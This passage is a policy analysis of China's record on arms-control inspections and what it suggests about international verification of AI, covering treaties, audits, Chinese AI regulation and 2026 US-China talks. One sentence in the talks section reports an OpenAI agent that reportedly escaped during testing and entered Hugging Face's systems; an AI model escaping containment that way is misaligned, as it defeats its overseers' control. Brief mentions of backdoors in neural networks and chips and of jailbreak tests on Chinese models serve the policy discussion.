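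The two accounts may be compatible, since China could have given notice of less than a day. China Daily is a state newspaper and its article is an opinion piece, so it is a good source for China's argument but not for judging who was right. Li's legal point is correct, but it does not explain why China would refuse to guarantee the United States a fixed period of notice, which would be a very small concession. Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches since 1988, when they were still Cold War enemies.

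China probably objects less to giving notice than to a US-led group trying to hold it to rules it had not accepted. A two-way agreement like the one with Russia might be easier to reach, and the new nuclear dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss it.

### Scientists working together

Chinese and American weapons scientists have cooperated more closely than their governments' positions suggest. From the mid-1990s, the American laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed test-ban monitoring and ways to protect and account for nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated some of the equipment together at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing.

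The exchanges ended amid American fears of espionage. In a report released in May 1999, a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen secret information on American warheads. China denied it. AI verification could face the same problem, because technical cooperation requires experts who understand the secret technology, and those are the people security services most fear letting meet foreigners. The episode also shows that the United States can be the side that ends cooperation.

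China and the United States resumed cooperation on a less sensitive subject, nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre in China. By the end of 2025 they had held 39 consultations about its work and five unofficial dialogues on nuclear security. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the centre organised more than 300 events over ten years for over 12,000 participants from China, the United States and neighbouring countries. The centre kept operating when official arms control talks stopped, probably because both governments fear nuclear terrorism and can work against it without revealing their weapons.

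Chinese scientists have also continued to study how to verify warheads. Under a disarmament treaty, a state might hand over fakes for dismantling and keep the real weapons. Inspectors would want to measure each object, but a detailed measurement could reveal a weapon's design. In April 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a possible solution that uses AI, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*. They built on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists had proposed together more than a decade earlier.

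The researchers simulated millions of weapon components, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others containing lead or uranium not enriched enough for a bomb. They trained a neural network to distinguish the two groups by the pattern of neutrons coming from each component. In an inspection, a polythene wall with 400 holes would stand between the object and the detector, scrambling the pattern enough to hide the object's shape but not its ability to sustain a chain reaction. The network would then classify the object as genuine or not.

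The two sides would repeat the test several times with random variations. If, for illustration, a fake had a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent rounds, its chance of passing all ten would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 1,000. Repetition can therefore make cheating very risky without a more revealing measurement.

British, American and Russian laboratories have mostly relied on "information barriers", electronic systems that process secret measurements and display only a yes or a no. The Chinese team objects that a complex device could contain a hidden back door. The criticism is fair, but a neural network can also contain a back door, and it may be harder to find. The team proposes that both sides write, train and check the software together and then seal it. The two sides would still need to agree on training data that resembled real warheads without revealing the designs.

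The method is far from ready for use. The team kept its warhead data secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the high accuracy it reports. The Chinese military would also have to believe that the system leaked nothing, and the United States would have to accept it in place of older methods. Even then, the method could test only objects that China chose to present. Finding undeclared warheads would require the kind of much wider access that Chinese diplomats have resisted since the test-ban talks.

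## What the cases share and which explanations fit

China lets nobody count its warheads, but its chemical industry receives more international inspections than any other country's. A useful explanation of its behaviour has to cover both facts. The table below lists the answers to the opening section's five questions for each arrangement. The chemical treaty and the test ban each have two entries because China treated their routine parts very differently from those triggered by an accusation.

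| Arrangement | Coverage | Who chooses the site | What triggers a visit | What China may withhold | Same burden for rivals? | China's later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards agreement, 1988 | Civilian plants that China lists | IAEA, from the list | The IAEA's schedule | Everything off the list; it can also withdraw material or plants | Roughly: all five nuclear-weapon states make voluntary offers | Cooperates; two plants under safeguards in 2024 |
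| Additional Protocol, 1998 | Reports on nuclear work with states without nuclear weapons | Nobody | No visits | Purely domestic work | No: the United States, Britain and France accept some access | First of the five to bring its protocol into force |
| Plutonium guidelines, 1997 | Yearly figures on civilian plutonium | Nobody | No visits | Military plutonium | Yes, among the countries that adopted them | No known report since the one for 2016 |
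| CWC, routine inspection | Declared chemical sites and abandoned weapons | OPCW | The OPCW's schedule | Trade secrets, under managed access | Yes | More than 540 industry inspections by March 2026 |
| CWC, challenge inspection | Any place in the country | The accuser | An accusation, unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Yes | Untested, because no state has asked for one |
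| CTBT, monitoring stations | Eleven stations and a laboratory | The negotiators, in advance | Sensors run all the time | In practice the data, until the treaty is in force | Yes | Slow; six of 12 facilities certified by April 2026 |
| CTBT, on-site inspection | The area around a suspicious event | The accuser | An accusation and 30 of 51 votes | Part of the area, under managed access | Yes | Signed but not ratified; not in force |
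| BWC | Yearly reports only | Nobody | No visits | Whatever it leaves out of the reports | Yes | Reports every year; calls for a verification protocol |
| Nuclear forces | Nothing | Nobody | No visits | Everything | No: Washington and Moscow inspected each other until 2020 | Declines limits; has discussed reciprocal site visits |

These are not nine independent tests. One bad experience, such as the search of the *Yinhe*, may have shaped more than one row.

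### Regularities and exceptions

China is most dependable at civilian sites it has declared. An international body chooses which of those sites to inspect in both the nuclear and chemical systems. Meier and Staack (2022) report in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* that the OPCW's routine inspections in China run without major problems.

China resists inspections most when a rival's suspicion could trigger them. It fought to raise the voting threshold for test-ban inspections, to keep intelligence gathered by spying out of inspection requests, and later to stop the OPCW from naming those responsible for chemical attacks. The CWC's challenge inspections are a large exception, since China accepted them on terms that make them hard to block.

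China generally keeps its military sites closed to inspectors. The army's Institute of Chemical Defence is an exception, but China has little reason to hide the institute's work on protection against chemical weapons.

China has been less reliable in voluntary reporting than in meeting binding duties. Besides the plutonium figures, it for a time withheld its reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which has listed governments' arms imports and exports since 1993. According to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, it skipped the reports for 1997 and 1998 to protest American entries for sales to Taiwan. Yet China has filed its BWC reports every year since 1989, and nobody checks those either. Some of the contrast with binding treaties is a selection effect, because China bargained hard over the treaties and the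 duties left in them were mostly ones it expected to be able to keep.

### What scholars have had to work with

Chinese leaders do not publish their deliberations, so their motives are hard to establish. *Social States* (Johnston 2007) relies heavily on interviews, more than 120 according to Ambrosetti's 2010 review, also titled *Social States*. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) draws on ten months at a Beijing research institute and conversations with officials, officers and scholars. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022), a study for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, reviews publicly available sources on China's mainstream thinking and general practice.

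Johnston's interviews date from 1996 to 2001 and are all anonymous, as Olson (2012) points out in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*. Medeiros's research ends at about the same time. The richest evidence about motives therefore comes from the years when China was joining treaties. There is much less evidence about its motives in the years when it stopped submitting plutonium reports and expanded its nuclear arsenal.

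### Military weakness

Wu's *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) traces China's attitude to the threats it faced before it could retaliate. The United States threatened it with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. In 1963 those two countries and Britain tried to bring China into a partial test ban to keep it from getting the bomb. Beijing came to believe that the strongest states finish their own testing and then write rules to stop everyone else's. Wu's *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) describes the resulting tradition of protecting military modernisation, putting the build-up of forces ahead of reassuring others, and keeping a great deal secret.

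This fits China's secrecy about its nuclear forces and its fear of inspectors at Lop Nur. It doesn't explain why China signed the test ban, since Wu believes the treaty locked China's weapons programme at a low technical level, especially in reliability and new warhead designs.

The plutonium reports also fit the weakness explanation badly. China sent them when its arsenal was small and stopped when it was about to expand, whereas a state that hides things out of weakness should have become more open as it grew stronger. Wu's point about modernisation helps explain the timing, because if China mainly wants to protect a build-up, it needs secrecy most while the build-up is going on. Weakness also explains little about chemical or biological inspection, since neither would reveal how to destroy China's missiles.

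### Reputation

In *Social States*, Johnston asks why a rising power would accept limits that did nothing for its relative strength. Johnston's answer is partly that Chinese diplomats cared about other governments' approval even when it brought no material benefit. *Status as a reward*, a commentary on international law, summarises this idea as "back-patting", in which praise reinforces a state's sense of its own worth and so encourages it to follow the rules.

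The test ban is the best evidence that international pressure influenced China. By early 1996 China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. Protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Central Asia, and the governments of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained formally. When China announced its testing moratorium that July, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China signed the treaty largely because of international pressure, despite deep misgivings among its military scientists.

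Pressure of this kind can work without changing anyone's mind. *Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy, agrees that Washington offered no payment and made no material threat, but argues that the United States and its allies used China's own words against it. After decades of demanding disarmament, Beijing could not easily oppose a treaty that nearly everyone supported. If China signed because its diplomats had come to believe in the ban, their support should have lasted, whereas the effect of shaming should have faded once no government was in a position to shame China. China has promised for years to promote ratification but hasn't ratified, and the United States is poorly placed to criticise it because it hasn't ratified either. That favours the shaming explanation, though only modestly, because believers in the ban could also have lost an argument inside the government.

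Money may have played a part too, though probably a minor one. Japan suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995 and restored them in 1997, and some analysts thought China cancelled a test in autumn 1995 to protect its aid. But China tested again in 1996, and Japan never cut the soft loans that made up most of its aid to China. Ambrosetti criticises Johnston for separating reputation so sharply from material power, and the Japanese grants illustrate how hard it is to separate the two.

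Concern for reputation does not explain several other cases. Johnston discusses two of them, China's refusal to sign the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and its resistance to criticism of its human rights record. China has also not ratified the test ban, has let the plutonium reports lapse, and has voted in small minorities at the OPCW. Image seems to matter most when the choice is public and simple, such as whether to sign a treaty. Few people outside the field notice a voting threshold or a missing table of figures, so China can protect itself there with little damage to its image.

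### A growing community of experts

Johnston's account of learning begins with China's entry into the Conference on Disarmament in 1980. Chinese diplomats had to prepare working papers and coordinate positions, so they copied other delegations' methods. The work created a group of specialists in the Foreign Ministry who had a stake in China's continued participation and gradually took over the lead on arms control from the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. The ministry gave arms control its own department in 1997. Garrett and Glaser (1995), in *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control*, thought that a stronger, Western-influenced community of this kind could move Beijing towards greater military transparency.

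Expertise helps explain how competently China carries out its commitments, but it does not explain well how far those commitments go. China had made every commitment in the table by the end of 1998, when its community of experts was still young. The experts have since grown in number, certified monitoring stations, catalogued thousands of chemicals and designed ways to verify warheads, but they have not won inspectors any major new right of entry. Expertise also helped China to narrow inspections, as its skilful bargaining over the test ban shows.

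A defender of the learning argument could reply that the lessons were interrupted. Exchanges between weapons laboratories ended after the American espionage allegations of the late 1990s. According to Wu, the Pentagon also stopped funding semi-official nuclear dialogues in 2019. Those dialogues had let officers of China's missile force hear foreign discussions and gain the confidence for official talks. This is a fair reply, but it makes learning depend on relations between the two governments, so those relations would explain much of China's record.

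### Trade and American pressure

Medeiros studied China's promises to limit nuclear and missile exports between 1980 and 2001, and found that American policy best explained the changes over time. That policy combined rewards, such as nuclear trade and satellite launches, with sanctions, which the United States imposed six times. Medeiros distinguishes changes that probably would not have happened without American action from those it only sped up.

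The same tools worked better on China's nuclear exports than on its missile exports. Medeiros attributes the difference to whether China accepted the principle behind a demand, whether its bureaucracy could carry it out, and what else Beijing wanted from its foreign relations. By the 1990s China had come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger. Its nuclear industry was also small, centralised and eager to trade, and in 1997 China promised not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran, even though the NPT allowed it. But Chinese strategists did not regard missile sales as harmful in themselves, the aerospace industry earned money from them, and Beijing used them as leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan. Sanctions over missile sales brought narrow promises, followed by arguments over what China had promised.

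The economic explanation accounts well for the 1988 safeguards agreement, since the United States, Britain and France had made IAEA membership a condition of nuclear commerce. The explanation also helps explain why China accepted chemical inspection, because the CWC barred trade in some chemicals with countries that had not joined. The Additional Protocol's focus on dealings abroad fits too, because Washington's concern was Chinese exports.

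This explanation is much weaker for the test ban, where Japan's grants were the only obvious money at stake. Medeiros himself says that specific American policies had little to do with China's decision to join the NPT. He also found that pressure could backfire, as when American plans for missile defence led China to go back on some export promises and lose interest in new treaties.

### Equal treatment and sovereignty

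Meier and Staack argue that China wants the same treatment as the United States and will not accept limits on its weapons unless similar ones bind Washington. That fits China's refusal to join talks on nuclear forces and its comfort with the CWC, which has one set of rules for everyone. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) reached a related conclusion in its analysis of China's 2025 arms control white paper: Beijing seems more interested in evening out nuclear deterrence with the United States than in arms control itself.

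But equal rules have not been enough to make China welcome inspectors. The test-ban treaty would have opened American and Chinese test sites to inspection on the same terms, and China still tried to make inspections harder to approve. China has also accepted inspection under unequal rules. It has the NPT's privileges for nuclear-weapon states, and in its Additional Protocol it gave inspectors less than the United States did. China also measures equality in whichever way suits it. In the test-ban talks it compared access to spy satellites, and with nuclear forces it compares the size of the arsenals.

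Sovereignty explains China's stance on who makes decisions better than its stance on admitting inspectors. Meier and Staack describe a Chinese preference for binding agreements between governments, with verification that intrudes as little as possible, and a suspicion that looser codes of conduct could become interference in internal affairs. China's demands for consensus and high voting thresholds fit this explanation, as does its objection to OPCW investigators assigning blame. But China has for years let a foreign organisation choose which of its factories to inspect, so it does not put sovereignty above everything.

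### Conduct that other powers share

Much of this behaviour is common among great powers. China kept testing during the test-ban talks and signed the treaty once it had finished, but *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) notes that France broke its own moratorium to carry out six final tests in 1995 and 1996. Bunn's *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing*, written after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, records that US Senate leaders then refused to let senators consider the treaty. Now that Russia has revoked its ratification, Britain and France are the only nuclear-weapon states whose ratifications still stand.

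China's positions on biological weapons verification and the Additional Protocol are hard to distinguish from those of the United States and Russia. The United States rejected the draft protocol on biological weapons, and Russia has held up the recent talks. Russia's Additional Protocol is about as narrow as China's, and the American one is broader but has a national security exclusion.

China can also be easier to deal with than Russia. At the NPT review conference in August 2022, China opposed new commitments on nuclear transparency, but the day before the conference ended it dropped its objection to the wording so that a final document could go forward. Russia then blocked the document. The conference's president told the Arms Control Association's journal that he saw no overall coordination between China and Russia.

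The clearest difference is in nuclear openness. Washington and Moscow opened missile bases to each other's inspectors even though they were enemies. China has never opened its bases to another country's inspectors, but neither have Britain and France, so a small arsenal may be the reason. China therefore stands out more for withholding figures on warheads and civilian plutonium that other nuclear powers have published.

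### American inspectors in Chinese accounting firms

All these explanations were made to fit arms control, so a case from another field is a better test of them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares in New York. It wants to see the auditors' working papers, which can hold detailed information about the companies. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations*, the board had never managed to fully inspect an accounting firm based in mainland China, and Chinese authorities had often interfered.

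Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which requires the board to decide each year whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections. According to CCH, a publisher of legal and business information, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors after three consecutive years of obstruction.

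China gave way in 2022, before any ban took effect. The board chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. According to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, its staff saw complete, unredacted working papers, kept the information they needed and interviewed whoever they wanted. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. It credited the new law with giving it the leverage (PCAOB 2022). The board has reason to praise a law that gave it power, but the timing supports its claim.

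The inspections led to public reports and fines. PCAOB's *All International Updates* lists the first reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms, published in May 2023, and fines that November totaling $7.9 million against three China-based firms and four people.

The deal is hard to reconcile with a strict view of sovereignty, since officials of a rival government chose the firms and read the files. It fits the economic explanation much better. It also limits Wu's argument, made about nuclear talks, that pressure on China is counterproductive. Unlike the missile sanctions, the audit law threatened one clear loss by a set date, let China avoid that loss by admitting inspectors, and kept the threat in place through an annual review.

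China also seems to have reduced what it might have to reveal. In August 2022, two weeks before the two sides signed their audit agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but leaving would also take their audit files out of the American regulator's reach in future. Similarly, the safeguards agreement lets inspectors choose freely from a list, but China can shorten that list.

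### Investigating the origins of COVID-19

China was much less accommodating when foreigners sought evidence about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. It did share the complete genetic sequence of the virus, as its State Council Information Office points out, and the sequence helped scientists elsewhere develop tests and vaccines.

In January and February 2021 an international team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan, where doctors identified the first cases of COVID-19. The team worked jointly with Chinese scientists and had no powers of its own. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in March that team members had difficulty getting raw data. In July the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, publicly rejected the plan, calling it arrogant towards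 science. In June 2025 Tedros said that China still had not supplied hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, fuller details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the laboratories' work and safety.

Concern for reputation does not explain this case well. China refused despite facing more public pressure than in 1996, presumably because a damaging finding would have hurt its image more than a refusal did. Sovereignty fits, and so does the table's explanation that China resists accusations, since President Trump had already blamed a Wuhan laboratory. China also had no treaty obligation to admit investigators, and nobody offered it much for doing so. None of this shows what the laboratories' records contain, since a government that expected an unfair verdict might refuse whether or not it had something to hide.

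The audit and COVID-19 cases suggest that China weighs what it would gain, or avoid losing, by granting access against the risk that inspectors will blame the state. They cannot show which consideration matters more, because both gave China reason to grant access in the audit case and reason not to in Wuhan. The *Yinhe* case helps a little, because there the two considerations conflicted. The United States had accused China directly, but the ship could not finish its voyage normally without a search, and China accepted one.

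## What China has said and done about checks on AI

In its main public statements on AI since 2023, the Chinese government has neither accepted nor rejected foreign inspection. It often calls for testing, monitoring and human control, but it has not said that anyone outside China should have a right to information about Chinese models or access to Chinese data centres. Its conduct is a little more informative. Chinese regulators examine the country's own AI companies, and they reacted sharply to the possibility that the US government might be able to monitor or control an American-designed chip.

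### The official texts

Xi Jinping announced China's first broad proposal on governing AI at an international forum in October 2023, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China called for a testing system based on levels of risk, and for AI that "can be reviewed, monitored, and traced", but did not say who would review it. The passage is about what developers should build, so it probably means each country's authorities would check their own companies. China also supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, without mentioning inspectors. It wanted a gradual approach and decisions by consensus, as it has at the OPCW and in nuclear disarmament.

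China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that July that AI needed evaluation over its whole life cycle, and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Someone would have to judge when to stop, and the quoted remarks don't specify whether that would be an international body or each government. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, compiled the document to show that China is willing to cooperate, but it contains no statement accepting foreign inspection.

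The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2025, was more specific about exchanging information. It proposed sharing information on safety risks and building "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition usually means that one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The countries would have to agree on methods and so would learn something about each other's standards, but foreign regulators would then rely on Chinese testers and do less testing themselves. China listed these platforms among its ideas for helping developing countries, so it may not have had the United States in mind. The plan also includes a common standard for computing power. China presented this as a way to build better infrastructure, but an inspectorate that measured computation would need a similar standard.

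On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). MIRI also quotes him urging constant work to "forestall loss of control", which suggests that he worries about AI systems themselves as well as the people who misuse them. But DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion hosted by Stanford University, points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean several things, including political control and cybersecurity. A government could keep political control by censoring chatbots without limiting how powerful they become.

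Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries an AI-powered weather warning system. The ministry's account has no comparable detail on who would do the monitoring or what they would be entitled to see. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was probably thinking of American export controls, but a Chinese negotiator could use the same words against an intrusive inspection.

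### A new organisation and a UN paper

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, said it would work on training, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and uses of AI, while the UN remained the "main channel" for governing the technology (China Daily, 2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by a regional communications body that includes Russia and several other former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source AI.

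None of these descriptions mentions a right to information or access. A summary could leave out such a clause, but the agreement is only nine pages long, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review by the registry for German internet addresses. China's nuclear safeguards agreement has 90 articles, covering matters such as notice, access and the protection of secrets. WAICO had 38 members by the end of August, but no Western state had joined, so it could not offer China access to American data centres in return for access to Chinese ones.

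WAICO might still develop into something stronger, since one organisation can provide both technical aid and inspection, as the IAEA does. But the IAEA's founders gave it safeguards powers in its original statute, and China's objections at the OPCW suggest that China would resist an organisation acquiring such powers later by majority vote. The researcher Veronika Blablová notes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will fund it. She sees it mostly as a container for AI projects that China already runs with other countries, but thinks it could make AI safer if it encouraged members to test models more rigorously.

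China made its most specific proposal on testing a few days after WAICO's launch. In a position paper for a UN meeting on cybersecurity, it called for a "global testing and evaluation standard and system" to rate the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. With a common standard, Chinese and American laboratories could run the same tests at home and compare the results. Tao and Sun do not report who would run the system or whether developers would have to admit outsiders. They also write that China insists every country may choose its own path in developing AI.

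| Text | Closest it comes to outside checks | Duty to give outsiders information | Right of access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Risk-based testing; UN talks on an institution | None | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Mutual recognition of safety assessments | None, though it encourages sharing | None |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Technological monitoring and early warning | None in the ministry's account | None in the ministry's account |
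| WAICO founding agreement, July 2026 | Common technical standards | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries |
| Position paper to the UN, July 2026 | A global standard and system for testing cyber risks | None in Global Times' account | None in Global Times' account |

China's silence on AI inspection does not amount to a refusal, since nobody has yet given it draft rules to respond to. It spelled out its objections to test-ban inspections in response to other governments' draft rules, and it set out detailed conditions for verifying nuclear disarmament when the UN asked for its views. But China has also demanded verification without a draft to respond to. It has called for inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention for more than twenty years, and it has made no similar demand for AI. This weakly suggests that China does not think it would gain from AI inspection.

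### The talks with the United States in 2026

Before 2026, China and the United States had held one official round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the second round of talks never took place. China's delegation to Geneva came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China therefore seems to have treated the talks more as a way to manage relations with Washington than as a negotiation over limits.

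Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's Foreign Ministry said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda and did not mention verification. Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society published its analysis.

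American officials said much more in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Bessent also wanted to build American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and spread them around the world. These remarks are good evidence of what Washington wanted, but China's short statement confirms none of them.

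Bessent's aim might not require either country to inspect the other, since each could make its own companies guard their models. But it would be awkward for China, because many of its leading companies publish models that anyone can download.

Chinese experts were more open than their government about acceptable terms. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, collected several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured a mutual exchange of incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but said that China would not accept reviews or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security to justify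 controls on civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. Inspectors would probably find it hard to accept the exclusion of cloud services, because cloud companies own much of the computing power that inspectors would want to count.

By early September the dialogue had still not taken place. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, observed that Beijing had not published an agenda or objectives, which left Washington to suggest many of the topics. She proposed a regular technical working group and designated contact points for AI emergencies. One of her examples was an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source Chinese model helped contain it.

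On 22 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about AI and the coming Xi-Trump summit. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China had repeatedly stated its position, according to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026). Later that month Xinhua announced the agreement on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks and is close to what Xiao had suggested. It should be easy for China to accept, much like the missile-launch notices it already gives Washington voluntarily.

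The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little in writing beyond Xi's general appeals on AI safety and human control. The declaration that the two leaders issued with Putin had four points, none of them about AI. American and Chinese experts published a joint paper on verification that month, but it did not commit either government.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) forecast that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now, and the slow pace fits that forecast. Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, recommends that each country make its own AI safer and tell the other how. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese assurance that someone was testing for a given danger, but they could often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously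 about it. Such conversations would be useful but fall well short of verification, because a government can understand a risk and still decide to take it.

Sheehan also argues that the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser chip export controls. China may well try to link the two, given that it broke off nuclear talks over American arms transfers to Taiwan. Xiao already advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks.

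### How China inspects its own AI companies

At home, Chinese officials can demand a good deal of information from AI companies. According to Sheehan, China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations in about four years, including compulsory registration and testing of models. The main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials may inspect the service, and the company must then explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and provide any technical help the officials need.

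A technical standard issued in February 2024 indicates what the tests involve. The company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values".

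A model could pass such tests and still help someone attack a power grid. Sheehan notes that the early regulations mainly aimed to protect China's controls on information, though regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots, and are starting to apply them to AI agents. The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. An international limit would have to cover those systems, because the most dangerous model might still be in training or in use only inside the company.

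China's checks on AI are good evidence that it could prepare its companies for AI inspection. AI companies already file declarations, answer officials' questions and keep records of their tests, as chemical companies do under China's permit system. But the checks give little reason to think that China would let foreigners see the results. The 2023 measures forbid officials and testers to disclose state or trade secrets learned during an inspection, so Beijing would probably have to change its rules before it could share much with an international body.

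China would also have to decide who should deal with the inspectors. According to the Asia Society, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in AI policy, and none of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. China solved a similar problem for chemicals by having one office coordinate seventeen government bodies. The United States has much the same difficulty with AI. Its main testing centre, CAISI, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

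### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, and the US government had agreed about two weeks before the summons to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoors and hand over documents, but published no evidence that they existed. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

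China raised similar worries about the more powerful H200. Under American rules from January 2026, these chips had to pass through the United States for testing before they could be shipped to China, and the US government took a share of the revenue. Fudan University reports that the rules increased Chinese fears of tampering in transit. The United States approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May.

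Security may not have been China's only motive. It wants its own chip industry to grow, and a warning about foreign chips encourages companies to buy Chinese ones. Trump said China had not approved the H200 purchases because "they want to develop their own". The two motives are hard to separate, since a country that feared remote shutdown would also want to make its own chips.

The dispute is strong evidence that China would reject a monitoring function that the United States added to chips unilaterally. It is weaker evidence that China would reject one that both governments had agreed on and whose design Chinese engineers could examine, because the regulator's complaint was about hidden controls. Even an agreed system would have to cover Chinese hardware as well as American chips, because Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025.

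Each country now also suspects the other's software. According to Xiao, a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Inspectors from either side would therefore have trouble getting their own equipment or programs into the other's data centres.

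### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Foreign researchers can test many Chinese models without permission because the companies publish the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Researchers can download these models, run them on their own computers and try to make them misbehave. CEIAS cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. CAISI has also assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although the Asia Society warns that American assessments of Chinese companies are sometimes politicised.

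Companies that publish their weights in a sense consent to these tests. But they publish mainly to win users, and the tests cannot show how a company trained the model or whether it has a more capable one that it has not released. It would mean more if a Chinese developer let foreign evaluators examine a model before release. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, took a small step in that direction at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it joined Western developers in promising to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when that is. No Chinese developer appears to have announced an agreement to let a foreign government test its unreleased models, and American developers do not appear to have offered China that access either.

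## Which forms of AI inspection the record makes likely or unlikely

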